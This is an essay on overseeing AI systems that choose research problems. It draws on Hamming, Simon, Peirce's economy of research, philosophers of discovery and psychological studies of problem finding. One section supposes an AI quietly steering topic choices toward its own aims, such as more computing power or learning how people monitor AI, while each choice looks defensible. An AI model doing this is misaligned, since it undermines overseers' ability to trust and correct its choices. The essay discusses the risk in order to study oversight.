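# Can anyone oversee an AI that chooses which research problems to pursue?

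## What it means to choose a research problem, and why the choice is hard to check

Problem choice means deciding which question to work on, before deciding how to answer it. A doctoral student does this when choosing a thesis topic, and a funding agency does it for hundreds of people when it decides which projects to fund. AI systems now do much of the work that follows, such as writing code, running experiments and proving theorems, but people still mostly choose the problems. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) observe that humans choose the targets even where AI agents run much of the discovery process alone. If people hand this decision to AI, somebody will have to check the AI's choices. The overseer is whoever has the power to approve, correct or stop those choices.

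Suppose a public health institute gives an AI system a year of computing power and asks it what to study. The system first chooses a research problem. It proposes to study how gut bacteria pass genes for antibiotic resistance to one another, though it could have picked forecasting next winter's flu strains or finding out why a malaria drug fails in some patients. Next it chooses which experiments to run, such as simulating gene exchange at different drug doses or searching stored genomes for traces of past exchanges. Then it carries out the experiments, which includes cleaning the data and writing and debugging the simulation.

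The three decisions call on different strengths, though they are easy to confuse because a working scientist may make all of them in one afternoon. In *You and Your Research*, a talk about his thirty years as a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, Hamming (1986) describes a colleague, Bill Pfann, who knew little mathematics and could hardly explain what he was after. Pfann's problem seemed interesting, so Hamming showed him how to run the computers. Pfann went on to collect all the prizes in his field, having supplied the problem while Hamming gave him the means to work on it. Employers make the same distinctions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff who start by executing tasks, move up to designing an approach, and decide which problems deserve work only at the most senior levels.

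### Research taste

Research taste is good judgment, before the results are in, about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. At Bell Labs, Hamming joined the chemists' lunch table and asked what the important problems of their field were. A week or so later he asked which important problems they were working on, and finally he asked why they were at Bell Labs if their work was not important and would not lead to anything important. He had to eat elsewhere after that, but one chemist, Dave McCall, thought about the question all summer and soon became head of his department. Hamming never heard of the others again. This is weak evidence that the choice of problem made the difference, since McCall also told Hamming that he hadn't changed his research.

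Hamming considered a problem important only if someone had "a reasonable attack" on it. He therefore denied that time travel, teleportation and antigravity were important problems, and nobody at Bell Labs worked on them, though solving any of them would have brought a Nobel Prize. He thought great scientists keep ten to twenty problems in mind and wait for a way to attack them. The biologist Uri Alon (2009) plots similar considerations, feasibility and interest, on the two axes of a diagram.

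If a problem is important only when someone has a workable approach to it, then its importance depends on who is working on it. An AI that proposed to spend the year on antigravity would either be foolish or have found an approach that nobody else had seen, and an overseer who could not follow the approach would have no way to tell which.

Other researchers define taste more broadly. Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, who both study the inner workings of neural networks, say it guides every open-ended decision in a project for which there is no obvious way to find the right answer. These decisions include choosing the problem and telling a decisive experiment from an inconclusive one. *TastyBench*, a test that Parv Mahajan and two co-authors posted in December 2025, adopts this definition and divides taste into two kinds. Strategic taste guides which problem to pursue, including when an odd result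 deserves a detour, while tactical taste guides how to pursue it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures something close to tactical taste, which it calls experimental taste, by testing how well experiments are designed and interpreted when somebody else has chosen the problem.

The wide definition suggests a single skill used in many decisions, and a person who improves at one part may well improve at the rest, though not at the same speed. Experimental results can come back in hours or days, while a verdict on a whole project takes months or years, so a researcher gets far more practice at choosing how to pursue a problem than at choosing the problem. In AI systems, the parts also seem to be separate abilities, with no simple order from weakest to strongest. *IdeaTaste* (2026) finds language-model agents weaker at deciding how to pursue a topic than at knowing what to work on, and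 *rTaste* (2026) treats testing or extending a published paper as a different capability from proposing new research.

### Problems that come with a test and problems that do not

The usual way to describe the difference between the institute's question and an exam question comes from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, lists the characteristics of a well-structured problem, which other writers call well-defined. It must have a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply that test. The solver must be able to represent the starting point, the goal, every state in between, the moves from one state to the next, and anything it may learn along the way. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the solver must also have an accurate picture of how the world responds. All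 of this must take a practical amount of computation.

Finding a proof in formal logic is close to a well-structured problem, because a mechanical proof checker can test the result. Designing a house is an ill-structured, or ill-defined, problem. The architect starts with no definite criterion for a good house, and nobody could list all the options in advance (Simon's list of building materials includes ice and camel's hides). Even a finished plan predicts the building badly. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked, though he didn't design them to. Choosing what to study for a year presents all the same difficulties.

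Simon thought the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems was vague, and he denied that AI needed a new kind of process to handle the ill-structured ones. He came close to saying that every well-structured problem is an ill-structured one that somebody has prepared for a solver. His example was chess, where the best move is well defined in principle but no machine can compute it in practice. The program instead picks the move with the highest approximate score, which can be far from the move that wins. Such a score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what one wants, as citations and reviewers' marks are for the worth of research. One can always make problem choice well defined by telling the system to pick the topic with the most expected citations, but the difficulty then lies in judging whether that was the right thing to ask for.

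The overseer also receives a different kind of response to each type of problem. In SERC's *Well structured versus Ill structured problems*, a teaching resource from Carleton College, a well-structured problem gets a right answer, while an ill-structured one gets a claim and an argument for it.

### Why checking is often easier than finding

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second, and *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out that the security of the internet rests on this gap. Sudoku has the same gap on a smaller scale. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) applies the idea to the output of language models. A programmer can check code by compiling and running it, at least up to what the tests cover, and a proof assistant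 such as Lean can check a proof line by line. In each case, the question fixes in advance what counts as an answer, and the answer contains everything needed to check it. The checker can therefore be much less able than the finder, which is why people can rely on a machine's proof that they could never have found themselves.

A choice of problem has neither feature. Lean will pass a proof of a pointless theorem just as it passes a proof of a deep one, because the worth of the theorem is no part of what it tests. The claim behind a choice is also of another kind. Write V₁ for the worth, once finished, of the project that the system picked, and V₂, V₃ and so on for the worth of the projects it passed over. To pick the first project is to claim that

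E[V₁] ≥ E[Vⱼ] for every other project j within reach,

where E stands for the value one should expect before starting. All the overseer ever gets to set against this claim is one realised value of V₁. Four things stand in the way of using it.

The value of a line of research can take longer to show than the work takes to finish. Alon warns that a typical project takes years even when it looks doable in months. Hamming noticed that colleagues who kept their office doors closed got more done in the short term, but ten years later did not quite know which problems were worth working on. He admitted that he could not prove the closed doors were the cause. But anyone checking output in the first year would have ranked these colleagues above the ones who kept stopping to talk.

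When nobody pursues an available project, its result normally stays unknown, and so does its value. Hamming repeats a story, which he could not vouch for, that physicists at Berkeley had collected data showing nuclear fission but never analysed them because they were busy building more equipment. They learned what they had missed only because scientists in Europe made the discovery. If nobody else had made it, building the equipment would have looked like a good choice.

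A single result is also mostly luck. Hamming worked on coding theory while sharing an office with Claude Shannon, who was creating information theory at the time, and he granted that the particular thing a scientist does is luck. But he thought luck was not everything, because Einstein and Shannon each did several good things. An overseer would need many repetitions to judge a chooser this way. Suppose one chooser's projects succeed one time in five and another's succeed one time in ten. After one project each, the better chooser has an 18 percent chance of being ahead and an 8 percent chance of being behind, and otherwise they are level. Telling the two apart by the usual statistical standards takes about 200 finished projects from each.

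Finally, the worth of a project depends on what people value and on what other researchers are doing. *How to develop a research question, Part II* (2014) quotes Alon, who calls the interest of a problem "subjective and personal". *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle* describes the trade-off scientists face between a small niche, where it is easier to be first but few peers will notice, and a crowded field, where priority is hard to win but worth more. In Stanford News' *How to pick* (2024), the Stanford bioengineer Michael Fischbach, who teaches a course on picking problems, lists joining a trend too late as one of the traps. If three other institutes start work on resistance genes in the same month, the system's choice gets worse even though the project itself is unchanged.

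These obstacles make AI harder to train as well as harder to oversee. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that an AI is easy to train on a task to the extent that people agree on what a good solution is and can check solutions in seconds, check many at once, check them with little noise, and rank them. Problem choice meets none of these conditions well. If the law holds, developers should expect AI systems to be much better at solving problems than at choosing them, and should be slow to discover the gap. The law is only a rule of thumb, however, and Anthropic raises the possibility that research taste is another ability that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire.

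### Three jobs for an overseer

The overseer's obvious job is to judge whether the AI's choices are good. Since results come too late to help, the overseer has to rely on a proposal, meaning a written plan for research not yet done, and on whatever track record exists. Able people get this judgment wrong. Hamming says he would have fired a colleague named Clogston, who didn't seem to him to have much. Another manager kept Clogston on, and he produced the Clogston cable and then a steady stream of good ideas. Others misjudged Hamming too. When he told the vice presidents of Bell Labs that nine in ten experiments would one day run on computers, they dismissed him as a crazy mathematician and built laboratories they turned out not to need.

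An overseer also needs to notice whether the AI steers research toward aims of its own, which a system could do while passing every test of quality. Suppose ten topics look equally promising and it always recommends the one that needs the most computing power, or the one that would teach it most about how people monitor AI. Each choice is defensible on its own, so the overseer would have to look for a pattern across many choices. Models do have preferences that an overseer could look for. Trehan and Chopra showed eight models 80 pairs of next steps for real machine-learning projects. One step in each pair came from the project's own authors and the other from a similar paper. Depending on the model, in 15 to 36 percent of the pairs it preferred the outside step even when the researchers swapped the order. At least four models shared that preference on 24 of the pairs, so a second model would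 be a doubtful check on the first. But a steady preference is much less than a hidden aim, and in a small pilot with ten people, 39 percent of the choices also went against the authors.

In his talk, Hamming unintentionally gives a fair description of the problem an overseer faces. He advised listeners to do what they wanted without asking, so that the boss would face an accomplished fact and have no chance to refuse. When he wanted more computing capacity, he sent disappointed colleagues to complain to his vice president until he got it. Hamming believed this served Bell Labs, and he may well have been right. But his bosses would have seen much the same behaviour from someone who was wrong about that, or who wanted more computing capacity only because he liked computers.

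The remaining job is to decide whose purposes the research serves, and the system's taste can't settle that, however good it is. Whether a question is worth the money can depend on which institution is asking it. In Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, an Anthropic researcher recalls pursuing a question during a PhD because it was interesting, whereas the company's test is whether the answer would help make its model Claude smarter. The health institute, its patients and a drug manufacturer might each want the same machine to spend the year on different work, and all three could be reasoning well.

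Hamming had a dispute of this kind with his boss, Sergei Schelkunoff. A military visitor wanted a calculation by Friday, but Hamming had already promised the computer to a group of scientists with many small problems. Schelkunoff ordered him to run the military job. Hamming delivered it late on Friday afternoon, then pointed out to Schelkunoff that the visitor was leaving for the weekend without the results. On Monday Schelkunoff telephoned to ask whether the visitor had come in to work on them, and he had not. From then on Schelkunoff let Hamming set his own deadlines. Schelkunoff had checked only how urgent one job was, and Hamming had picked that job for him. After that Friday, Hamming also largely decided whether the military or the scientists had the better claim on the computer, which the check had not tested.

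## Philosophers on whether choosing problems has rules

An overseer who asks an AI why it chose one problem over another assumes that some reasons are better than others. Twentieth-century philosophers of science argued for decades over the related question of whether there are rules for arriving at a new scientific idea or only rules for testing it afterwards. They mostly meant hypotheses, which are proposed answers, so their arguments need some adjustment before they apply to choosing questions.

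### Having an idea and defending it

In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the way a thinker finds a theorem from the way he presents it to the public. He called the first the context of discovery and the second the context of justification. In a passage quoted in *The Fall of Reichenbach*, he assigns discovery to psychology and justification to the logic of science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, he thought discoverers often reason by induction but regarded this as a fact about their psychology.

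Karl Popper was blunter, writing in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that the act of inventing a theory did not seem to him "to call for logical analysis", or to allow any. He thought that how a musical theme or a scientific theory occurs to someone may interest a psychologist, but that logic deals only with whether anyone can justify the idea and test it. Laudan (1981), in *Why was the logic of discovery abandoned?*, jokes about the book's title, since Popper believed there was no logic of discovery.

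Popper's opponents mostly grant that no recipe produces new ideas, but someone choosing a problem usually has plenty of ideas already. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, quotes the American philosopher and scientist Charles Sanders Peirce, who complained that hypotheses "inundate us in an overwhelming flood" while testing each one takes time, energy and money. Popper's argument concerns where ideas come from, so it leaves open which untested idea a laboratory should take up first.

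Norwood Russell Hanson, writing in the 1950s and 1960s, thought that scientists do reason their way to new hypotheses, by a pattern he called abduction and traced to Peirce. A scientist finds a surprising fact. The fact would not be surprising if a certain type of hypothesis were true, so there is good reason to work out a hypothesis of that type. Suppose the health institute finds resistant gut bacteria in people who have never taken antibiotics. This would not be surprising if bacteria passed resistance genes to one another, so the institute has good reason to investigate gene exchange.

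Hanson's main example was Kepler's discovery that Mars moves in an ellipse, though scholars now widely reject his account of it. Critics also found the pattern too permissive, because many hypotheses would remove the same surprise. The people in the study, for example, might have eaten meat from treated animals or caught the bacteria from a relative. Somebody also has to think of gene exchange before the second step can begin. Laudan concluded that abduction is a way of evaluating hypotheses, not of discovering them. This is hardly a criticism for problem choice, since a chooser needs a reason to work on something and Hanson's last step provides one. The real weakness is that abduction doesn't rank hypotheses. It gives a reason to pursue each of the three explanations but no way to divide a year's computing power among them.

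Herbert Simon's *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?* (1973) answers yes. Simon treats discovery as problem solving, a search for a sequence of permitted moves that leads from a starting point to a goal. There are usually far too many sequences to try, so the solver uses heuristics, rules of thumb that skip unpromising ones. Heuristics don't guarantee a solution, but if one set finds solutions faster than another, there are better and worse ways to discover things, and a philosopher can recommend the better ones. In a late-career retrospective quoted in Mind Hacks' *The scientist as problem solver* (2015), Simon concluded that if scientists are problem solvers, science needs no separate theory of discovery.

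This is the strongest case for denying that choosing problems is a separate ability, but it depends on somebody having set the goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that scientific problems often arrive without a defined goal or a defined set of options, and that the early discovery programs could not select the relevant data on their own. Simon could reply that setting the goal is one more search. But that search would need its own test for a good goal, and the only quick tests of a research problem's worth are proxies. His standard for heuristics is also hard to apply, because showing that one set of rules for choosing problems beats another requires somebody to follow both and compare the results. Even someone who believes such rules exist would therefore need a long record of choices to find out which rules work better.

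Laudan explained the decline of the logic of discovery historically. Early modern writers, as he read them, thought that the right method made the knowledge it produced secure, so a method of discovery was also a proof of quality. By the nineteenth century, scientists judged a theory by comparing its consequences with observation. It no longer mattered how anyone had arrived at the theory, so philosophers had no more use for a logic of discovery. Later historians found the change more gradual than he described.

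The explanation is persuasive for theories but fails for choices of problem. Scientists can ignore where a theory came from because they can test it later. Someone who must approve a choice of problem has to decide before the choice has any consequences, and will normally never see what the unchosen projects would have produced. How the chooser arrived at the choice is therefore some of the best evidence available.

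### Working on an idea without believing it

In 1977 Laudan had already described a stage between having an idea and accepting it. He called it the context of pursuit, where scientists decide which theory to work on, and separated it from the context of acceptance, where they decide which to treat as true. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that bacteria cause peptic ulcers, most research pointed to stomach acid as the cause, so their theory was not yet fit to accept but was well worth testing. David Hilbert's work on the algebra of invariants, by contrast, was fit to accept because it solved a long-standing problem, but it left little to work on next.

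Laudan also proposed the rule that it is always rational to pursue whichever research tradition is solving new problems fastest. This explains why chemists took up John Dalton's atomic theory in the early nineteenth century. The rival theory, which held that each element combines more readily with some elements than with others, had a century of successes. But Dalton's theory predicted that substances combine in fixed ratios, which gave chemists a long list of atomic weights to measure.

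An overseer could apply Laudan's rule from published results alone, without having to follow the chooser's reasoning. But as Fischer points out, a new idea has no rate of progress, so the first people to work on it must have had some other reason. The rate also depends on the period one counts. Particle physics looks slow if the count begins after the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, and fast if it includes the twentieth century. And a neglected idea makes no progress because nobody is working on it, so an overseer who followed the rule would keep sending researchers to ideas that others were already working on.

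Later philosophers therefore looked for signs of promise that are visible at the start. Laurie Anne Whitt (1992) counted analogies with something well understood as one such sign. Ernest Rutherford could compare the atom with the solar system, whose mechanics he knew, and the comparison suggested quantities to work out. Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer (2014) compare a young theory to a painter's sketch, which cannot compete with finished paintings but may already show that the finished painting will be good. They ask how well the theory's parts would fit together and how much it would explain once developed. Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift did well by this standard in the early twentieth century, because a single claim could explain both the matching coastlines and the matching fossils.

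Scientists can put reasons like these in a proposal, where an overseer can read them. Particle physics shows how much this helps. From the 1980s, physicists had a "no-lose" argument for the experiments that eventually found the Higgs boson: they would learn a great deal whether they found the particle or ruled it out. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) uses this argument as a model of careful weighing. Many physicists also believed that further new particles lay within reach, because without them the mass of the Higgs boson seemed to require an implausible fine-tuning of the theory's numbers. This belief supported a family of theories called supersymmetry, which in turn promised to explain the apparent fine-tuning. The ideas fitted together very well, but since 2012 physicists have found no conclusive sign of any such particle.

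The physicists made both choices, other physicists could examine both arguments in full, and many accepted both. Expert scrutiny did not expose the weaker argument in advance. The no-lose argument did not depend on a guess about what the experiment would find, and an overseer can look for that feature.

Jamie Shaw (2022) draws a more radical conclusion. He argues that when research has no practical deadline, we may treat all proposals as equally likely to succeed, and the choice among them is a matter of taste in the everyday sense. His evidence is that reviewers' scores predict success to some degree over less than five years, but not beyond. Fischer replies that basic research has deadlines too, since a field that stops building experiments has nothing to train its young scientists on. This shows that somebody has to choose and that the choice has consequences, but not that anybody can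 choose well, which Shaw doubts.

Marina DiMarco and Kareem Khalifa (2022) propose less demanding rules. These include obligations, such as that scientists who can work on a vaccine should do so in a pandemic, and prohibitions, such as that nobody should pursue a question by making animals suffer needlessly. An overseer could apply these rules without forecasting anything. But a more important rule can override any of them, and they give little guidance on choosing among the many projects they permit.

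### Peirce's economy of research

Peirce had proposed an exact rule for choosing problems a century before this debate, in his *Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research* (1879). He published it while measuring gravity with pendulums for the United States Coast Survey. In *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, Wible (1994) thinks the *Note* has a claim to be the first piece of modern scientific research in economics. According to Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013), almost nobody noticed it until the philosopher Nicholas Rescher wrote about it in 1976.

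Peirce asked how to get the most valuable addition to knowledge from a fixed amount of money, time and energy. Let C be the whole budget and xᵢ the amount spent on problem i. Peirce defined the "economic urgency" yᵢ of a problem as the value of the next small improvement in knowledge divided by what that improvement costs. The best division of the budget satisfies

y₁(x₁) = y₂(x₂) = y₃(x₃) = …, with x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + … = C,

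for all the problems that receive any money. If the last pound bought more on one problem than on another, moving a pound from the second to the first would increase the total. Peirce put the same rule in words in a passage that a 2004 web edition prints as *§23. Economy of Research*. Start with the study that pays best, and continue until it pays no better than starting another. Then carry both forward together until a third pays as well.

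Suppose the health institute has £125,000 to divide between measuring how often a malaria drug fails and measuring how fast a flu strain spreads. Peirce valued knowledge by the wasted effort it prevents, so let each problem have a cost of remaining ignorance. After spending x thousand pounds on a problem, the institute still wastes 8,000/√x thousand pounds through its uncertainty about malaria, or 1,000/√x thousand through its uncertainty about flu. The square root reflects the usual rule in statistics that halving an error takes four times as many observations. The urgencies are the rates at which waste falls as spending rises:

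y₁ = 4,000/x₁^(3/2) and y₂ = 500/x₂^(3/2).

Setting them equal gives x₁ = 4x₂, so malaria gets £100,000 and flu gets £25,000. At that point another £1,000 would save about £4,000 on either problem. This split leaves £800,000 of waste for malaria and £200,000 for flu, £1 million in all, compared with about £1,138,000 under an equal split. Ignorance about malaria is eight times as costly, but malaria gets only four times the money because each further pound spent on it buys less than the one before.

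Peirce derived a more general formula for problems of measurement:

y = (h/k) · r⁴/√(a + r²),

where r is the present error, h reflects the value of the answer, k reflects the cost of observations, and a is a constant. Doubling the value of the answer doubles the urgency, but doubling the error multiplies it by something between eight and sixteen. Ignorance therefore counts for much more than value or cost. Peirce noted that William Wollaston had made great chemical discoveries with a few test tubes on a tea tray, and that a thousand chemists with elaborate equipment could no longer match them. If someone gave him an unrestricted research fund, he would keep existing teams at work while their training and instruments lasted and put most of the new money into new fields.

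The rule depends on diminishing returns, and research does not always oblige. Peirce later conceded that the curve of usefulness is "saw shaped". Lord Rayleigh's small correction to the density of nitrogen, for example, was worth far more than such corrections usually are, because it led to the discovery of argon. A difficult proof may be worth nothing until it is complete, so someone who looked only at what the next pound would buy would never begin. For such projects the chooser has to compare whole projects at their whole cost. Fischer gives the modern version, in which the worth of pursuing project R is its expected gain in knowledge minus its cost:

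PW(R) = EEG(R) − C(R).

The expected gain is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, added up over all the results.

Peirce could use his theory to decide how long to swing a pendulum with its heavy end up and how long with its heavy end down, because he could estimate the errors from experiments. Someone choosing a research topic rarely knows how much an answer would be worth or how quickly money would reduce the uncertainty. In basic research they may not know what results are possible, let alone their probabilities, and there is no agreed way to subtract a cost in pounds from a gain in knowledge. The formula also divides money only among problems that somebody has already thought of.

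These gaps limit what an overseer can learn from the calculation. If the malaria figure of 8,000 were wrong, and ignorance about malaria cost no more than ignorance about flu, an equal split would have been best and the institute's division would waste about £47,000 more. An overseer who checked the arithmetic would find no mistake. A single figure can also hide why a project scores well. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) objects that models of this kind do not account separately for how novel a hypothesis is or how easy it is to test.

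Peirce added that his theory assumed an investigator who wanted the truth. He wrote that the economics were "entirely different" for someone seeking personal distinction, and he supposed that such investigators understood this well enough.

### Sensing an answer before finding it

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought a scientist could have good grounds for choosing a problem without being able to state them. He began with a paradox from Plato's *Meno*. Searching for a solution looks pointless, because someone who knows what to look for has no problem left to solve, and someone who doesn't know can't expect to find it. Plato's Socrates answers that the soul recollects what it once knew. Polanyi's answer was tacit knowledge, which people have and use but can't fully put into words.

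In a passage from *The Tacit Dimension* that Joost Rekveld's *more Meno* reproduces, Polanyi describes seeing a problem as seeing something hidden. The scientist senses that facts nobody has yet connected belong together. The problem is good if this sense is correct, and original if nobody else can see what the scientist is anticipating. Polanyi thought the scientist can't simply list the clues because we know some things only by relying on them while we attend to something else. They lose their meaning when we look at them directly, much as a pianist may stumble when she starts watching her own fingers.

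Bradie (1974), in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, argues that one can escape the paradox without tacit knowledge. One way out is that a person can know how to recognise an answer without knowing the answer, as with the prime factors of a large number. This resolves the paradox for well-structured problems, but there is no such test for choosing a problem, so Polanyi's account is more persuasive there. It explains how an experienced scientist could choose problems better than chance while being able to say little to justify the choice. But it doesn't help an overseer tell that scientist from one whose equally strong hunch is wrong, because by Polanyi's definition a problem is good only if the hunch is true.

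Thomas Kuhn in effect replied in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He used "paradigm" for the theories, values and model solutions that a scientific community shares. A paradigm gives its members problems they can assume are soluble as long as they trust the paradigm. Their confidence that an answer exists then comes from the community's training and doesn't require private intuition.

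Nineteenth-century astronomers had this kind of confidence in Newton's theory of gravity. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, some of them looked for another planet, but there was none. Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's path. A supervisor trained in Newtonian astronomy could have approved both searches for the same sound reason. The check works while the paradigm holds, but the supervisor gets no warning when the paradigm stops holding. The check would also count against anyone who proposed replacing Newton's theory before it was visibly in trouble.

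### Examining the reasons or the record

If problem choice has rules, an overseer can examine an AI's reasons. The overseer can ask which other problems it considered, what it expected each to require and produce, and whether the choice follows from those estimates. A second expert can make the same estimates independently. In the malaria example, an independent estimate might have exposed the wrong figure, which checking the arithmetic could not have done.

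Duerr and Fischer suggest a further test. In their view, competent judges weigh qualities such as explanatory power and simplicity rather than calculate an idea's worth, and the weights they use in one case must fit their judgments in others. An overseer could therefore ask why an AI rejected one project as too speculative but accepted a more speculative one, without knowing how either project will turn out. This would catch a system that invents a new standard for each choice, but not one that applies a bad standard consistently.

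All these tests rely on what the chooser reports. Reichenbach said that the orderly argument a scientist publishes differs from the thinking that produced it, and he saw no harm in this because other people can test the argument. A research proposal differs from the thinking behind it in the same way, but if its case rests on a forecast that nobody can yet test, the overseer needs to know whether the stated reasons drove the choice. Even an honest chooser may state reasons that did not, because Polanyi's scientist would have to construct reasons for a choice that came from clues he could not list.

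If choosing problems has no rules, or none that a chooser can state, an overseer can judge the chooser only by its record of past choices. A good record would justify trusting even a chooser that could not explain its choices. But a short record mostly reflects luck, and a new AI system would start with no record.

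## The art students: psychologists measure problem finding

An overseer can examine a chooser's reasons or record, and can also watch the choosing itself. In the 1960s Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, psychologists at the University of Chicago, watched art students choose what to draw. Getzels believed that creative scientists stand out less for solving problems than for problem finding, which means noticing, framing and choosing a problem that nobody has set, but his evidence was mostly anecdotal. Csikszentmihalyi, who needed a doctoral topic, picked artists because they start with a blank sheet and an observer can follow every false start. Their book *The Creative Vision* (1976) made the study famous. *The Systems Model of Creativity* (Csikszentmihalyi, 2014) reprints the 1971 paper that contains the measurements.

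The two psychologists distinguished presented problems from discovered ones. Finding the area of a rectangle is a presented problem, because somebody supplies the question, the method is known and everyone agrees on what counts as an answer. A discovered problem lacks all three. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi (1984), in *Encontrar problemas y creatividad*, a Spanish extract from the book, describe the artist as creating a problem that did not exist before. Their distinction resembles Simon's distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems, but it puts more weight on who supplies the question. Csikszentmihalyi later used it against Simon's account of discovery.

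### Twenty-seven objects on a table

The students were 31 men in their third or fourth year at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago. Some already exhibited in galleries or had won prizes against professionals. Each student came alone to a studio where 27 objects lay on a table, including an antique book, a bunch of grapes, a gearshift, a velvet hat and a prism. He moved whichever objects he liked to a second table, arranged them and drew them, with no time limit. An observer took notes and photographed the drawing every six minutes. Afterwards, 23 of the students said this differed very little from how they normally worked.

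From the observer's record, the psychologists took three measures of each student's behavior before he began to draw: how many objects he touched, how rarely the other students chose the objects he picked (nearly everyone liked the book), and how closely he examined them. On the last measure, a student scored low for just carrying objects across, higher for feeling their weight or texture, and higher still for experiments such as looking through the prism. Three more measures covered the drawing stage. For each stage, the psychologists also gave each student a combined score, which was the number of measures on which he was above the group's median.

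Five well-known artists and critics then rated the drawings from 1 to 9 for originality, craftsmanship and overall aesthetic value, without knowing who had drawn them. The correlations below are on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

| Measure | Originality | Overall value | Craftsmanship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects touched before drawing | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Rarity of the objects chosen | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
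| Closeness of examination | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| **Combined score before drawing** | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Share of time before the final structure appeared | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.18 |
| Changes of paper, medium or arrangement | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Departures of the drawing from the arrangement | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **Combined score while drawing** | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

Students who explored more before drawing made drawings that the judges found more original, though not clearly better crafted. Exploration and originality correlated at 0.54, but with only 31 students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.75. The psychologists also reported that the correlation rose to 0.67 when they held the ratings for craft and overall value constant. That figure is shaky because originality and overall value correlated at 0.90, so little of the variation in originality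 was separate from overall value. The simple correlations in the paper also imply a value nearer 0.46.

The best-known version of the result has even less support. In his 2014 introduction, Csikszentmihalyi recalls that some drawings were recognisable from the first strokes while others ended up looking nothing like how they began, and that experts preferred the second kind. The 1971 paper measured almost the same thing, the share of time that passed before the final structure appeared, and found no relationship with any of the ratings.

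Some of the other correlations are partly built into the measurements. Rare objects tend to make an unusual drawing, whoever draws them. The psychologists also scored a drawing's departures from the arrangement as part of the student's process, but those departures were visible in the finished drawing that the judges scored. This can't explain everything, because touching objects and peering through them left no mark on the paper. But students who touched more objects also tended to choose rarer ones.

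The judges could see only the finished drawings, and they did not agree much. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a single judge's originality ratings had a reliability of 0.31, and pooling all five judges' ratings raised it to 0.69. One judge equated originality with honesty and naivety. The judges also could not separate a student's choice of problem from his skill in carrying it out, because no student drew the arrangements he had decided against.

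### What became of the artists

Sawyer's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* reports that the psychologists traced 27 of the students five years after graduation and asked about gallery shows, dealers, sales and museums. Of the 11 who had done the least problem finding, eight had left art. Sawyer, whose doctoral adviser was Csikszentmihalyi, calls the findings decisive.

That seems too strong for so few people. Accounts of the follow-up also disagree. HKU's *Problem finding in art* reports that all 31 students were traced and about half had left art. If half of the 27 in Sawyer's account had left, they must include five or six of the other 16. Then 73 percent of the 11 would have left, compared with roughly a third of the 16, and the gap would halve if two of the 11 had stayed in art instead.

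Eighteen years after graduation, some of the most promising students in the wider project were selling real estate or remodelling houses, and one was a plumbing contractor in New Jersey. The women, whom the still-life study had left out, had outscored the men on creativity tests and in their teachers' ratings of promise. Yet none of them was known professionally, while at least half a dozen men were becoming established. Csikszentmihalyi concluded that individual traits alone cannot explain creative success, because a small elite in each field decides what counts. Anyone who judged these students by their careers would have ranked half a dozen men above every woman, and that ranking would have reflected the art world more than the students' skill at choosing problems. A long record is therefore a weaker check on how well someone chooses problems than it seems.

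### Forty studies later

Other researchers tested the idea on different people and got mixed results, several of which Abdulla (2016) describes in *A Systematic Review and a Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Problem Finding*. Moore found a strong relationship among 16 adolescent writers. Bouchard and Drauden, using a method similar to the Chicago one, reported a negative relationship between formulating problems and solving them.

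Abdulla, Paek and colleagues (2018), in *Problem Finding and Creativity*, combined 40 studies of 6,649 people in total. The average correlation between problem finding and creativity was 0.22, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.32. If both traits follow a bell curve, an overseer who used only problem-finding scores to pick the more creative of two people would be right about 57 percent of the time at that correlation, and 68 percent of the time at the Chicago figure of 0.54.

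The individual correlations behind the average also varied widely, from −0.50 to 0.99, and chance differences between samples explain almost none of that spread. The 0.99 is hard to believe for two different traits, and it came from a sample of 2,636 people. Abdulla found that the average falls to about 0.20 without it. One 1996 study supplied 40 of the 196 correlations. A test also found signs of publication bias, so some weak results may never have been published.

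The correlation was 0.36 in writing, 0.20 in art and 0.16 in science and mathematics. It was higher in children (0.30) than in adults (0.21) or adolescents (0.11). It also depended on whether researchers counted a person's ideas, sorted them into types or scored how unusual they were. What the researchers called problem finding made no difference.

Problem finding is also called problem construction, the term Michael Mumford, Roni Reiter-Palmon and their colleagues use for turning a vague situation into a problem with definite goals. In a 1998 study, they gave 194 students a situation and asked them to restate the problem in as many ways as they could. In a 1993 study, as Abdulla describes it, 250 students solved puzzles from Raven's matrices, an intelligence test made of patterns with a missing piece, and then invented a puzzle of their own. Abdulla took a correlation with creativity of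 0.20 from each of these studies, and correlations ranging from −0.11 to 0.34 from a 1997 study by the same group.

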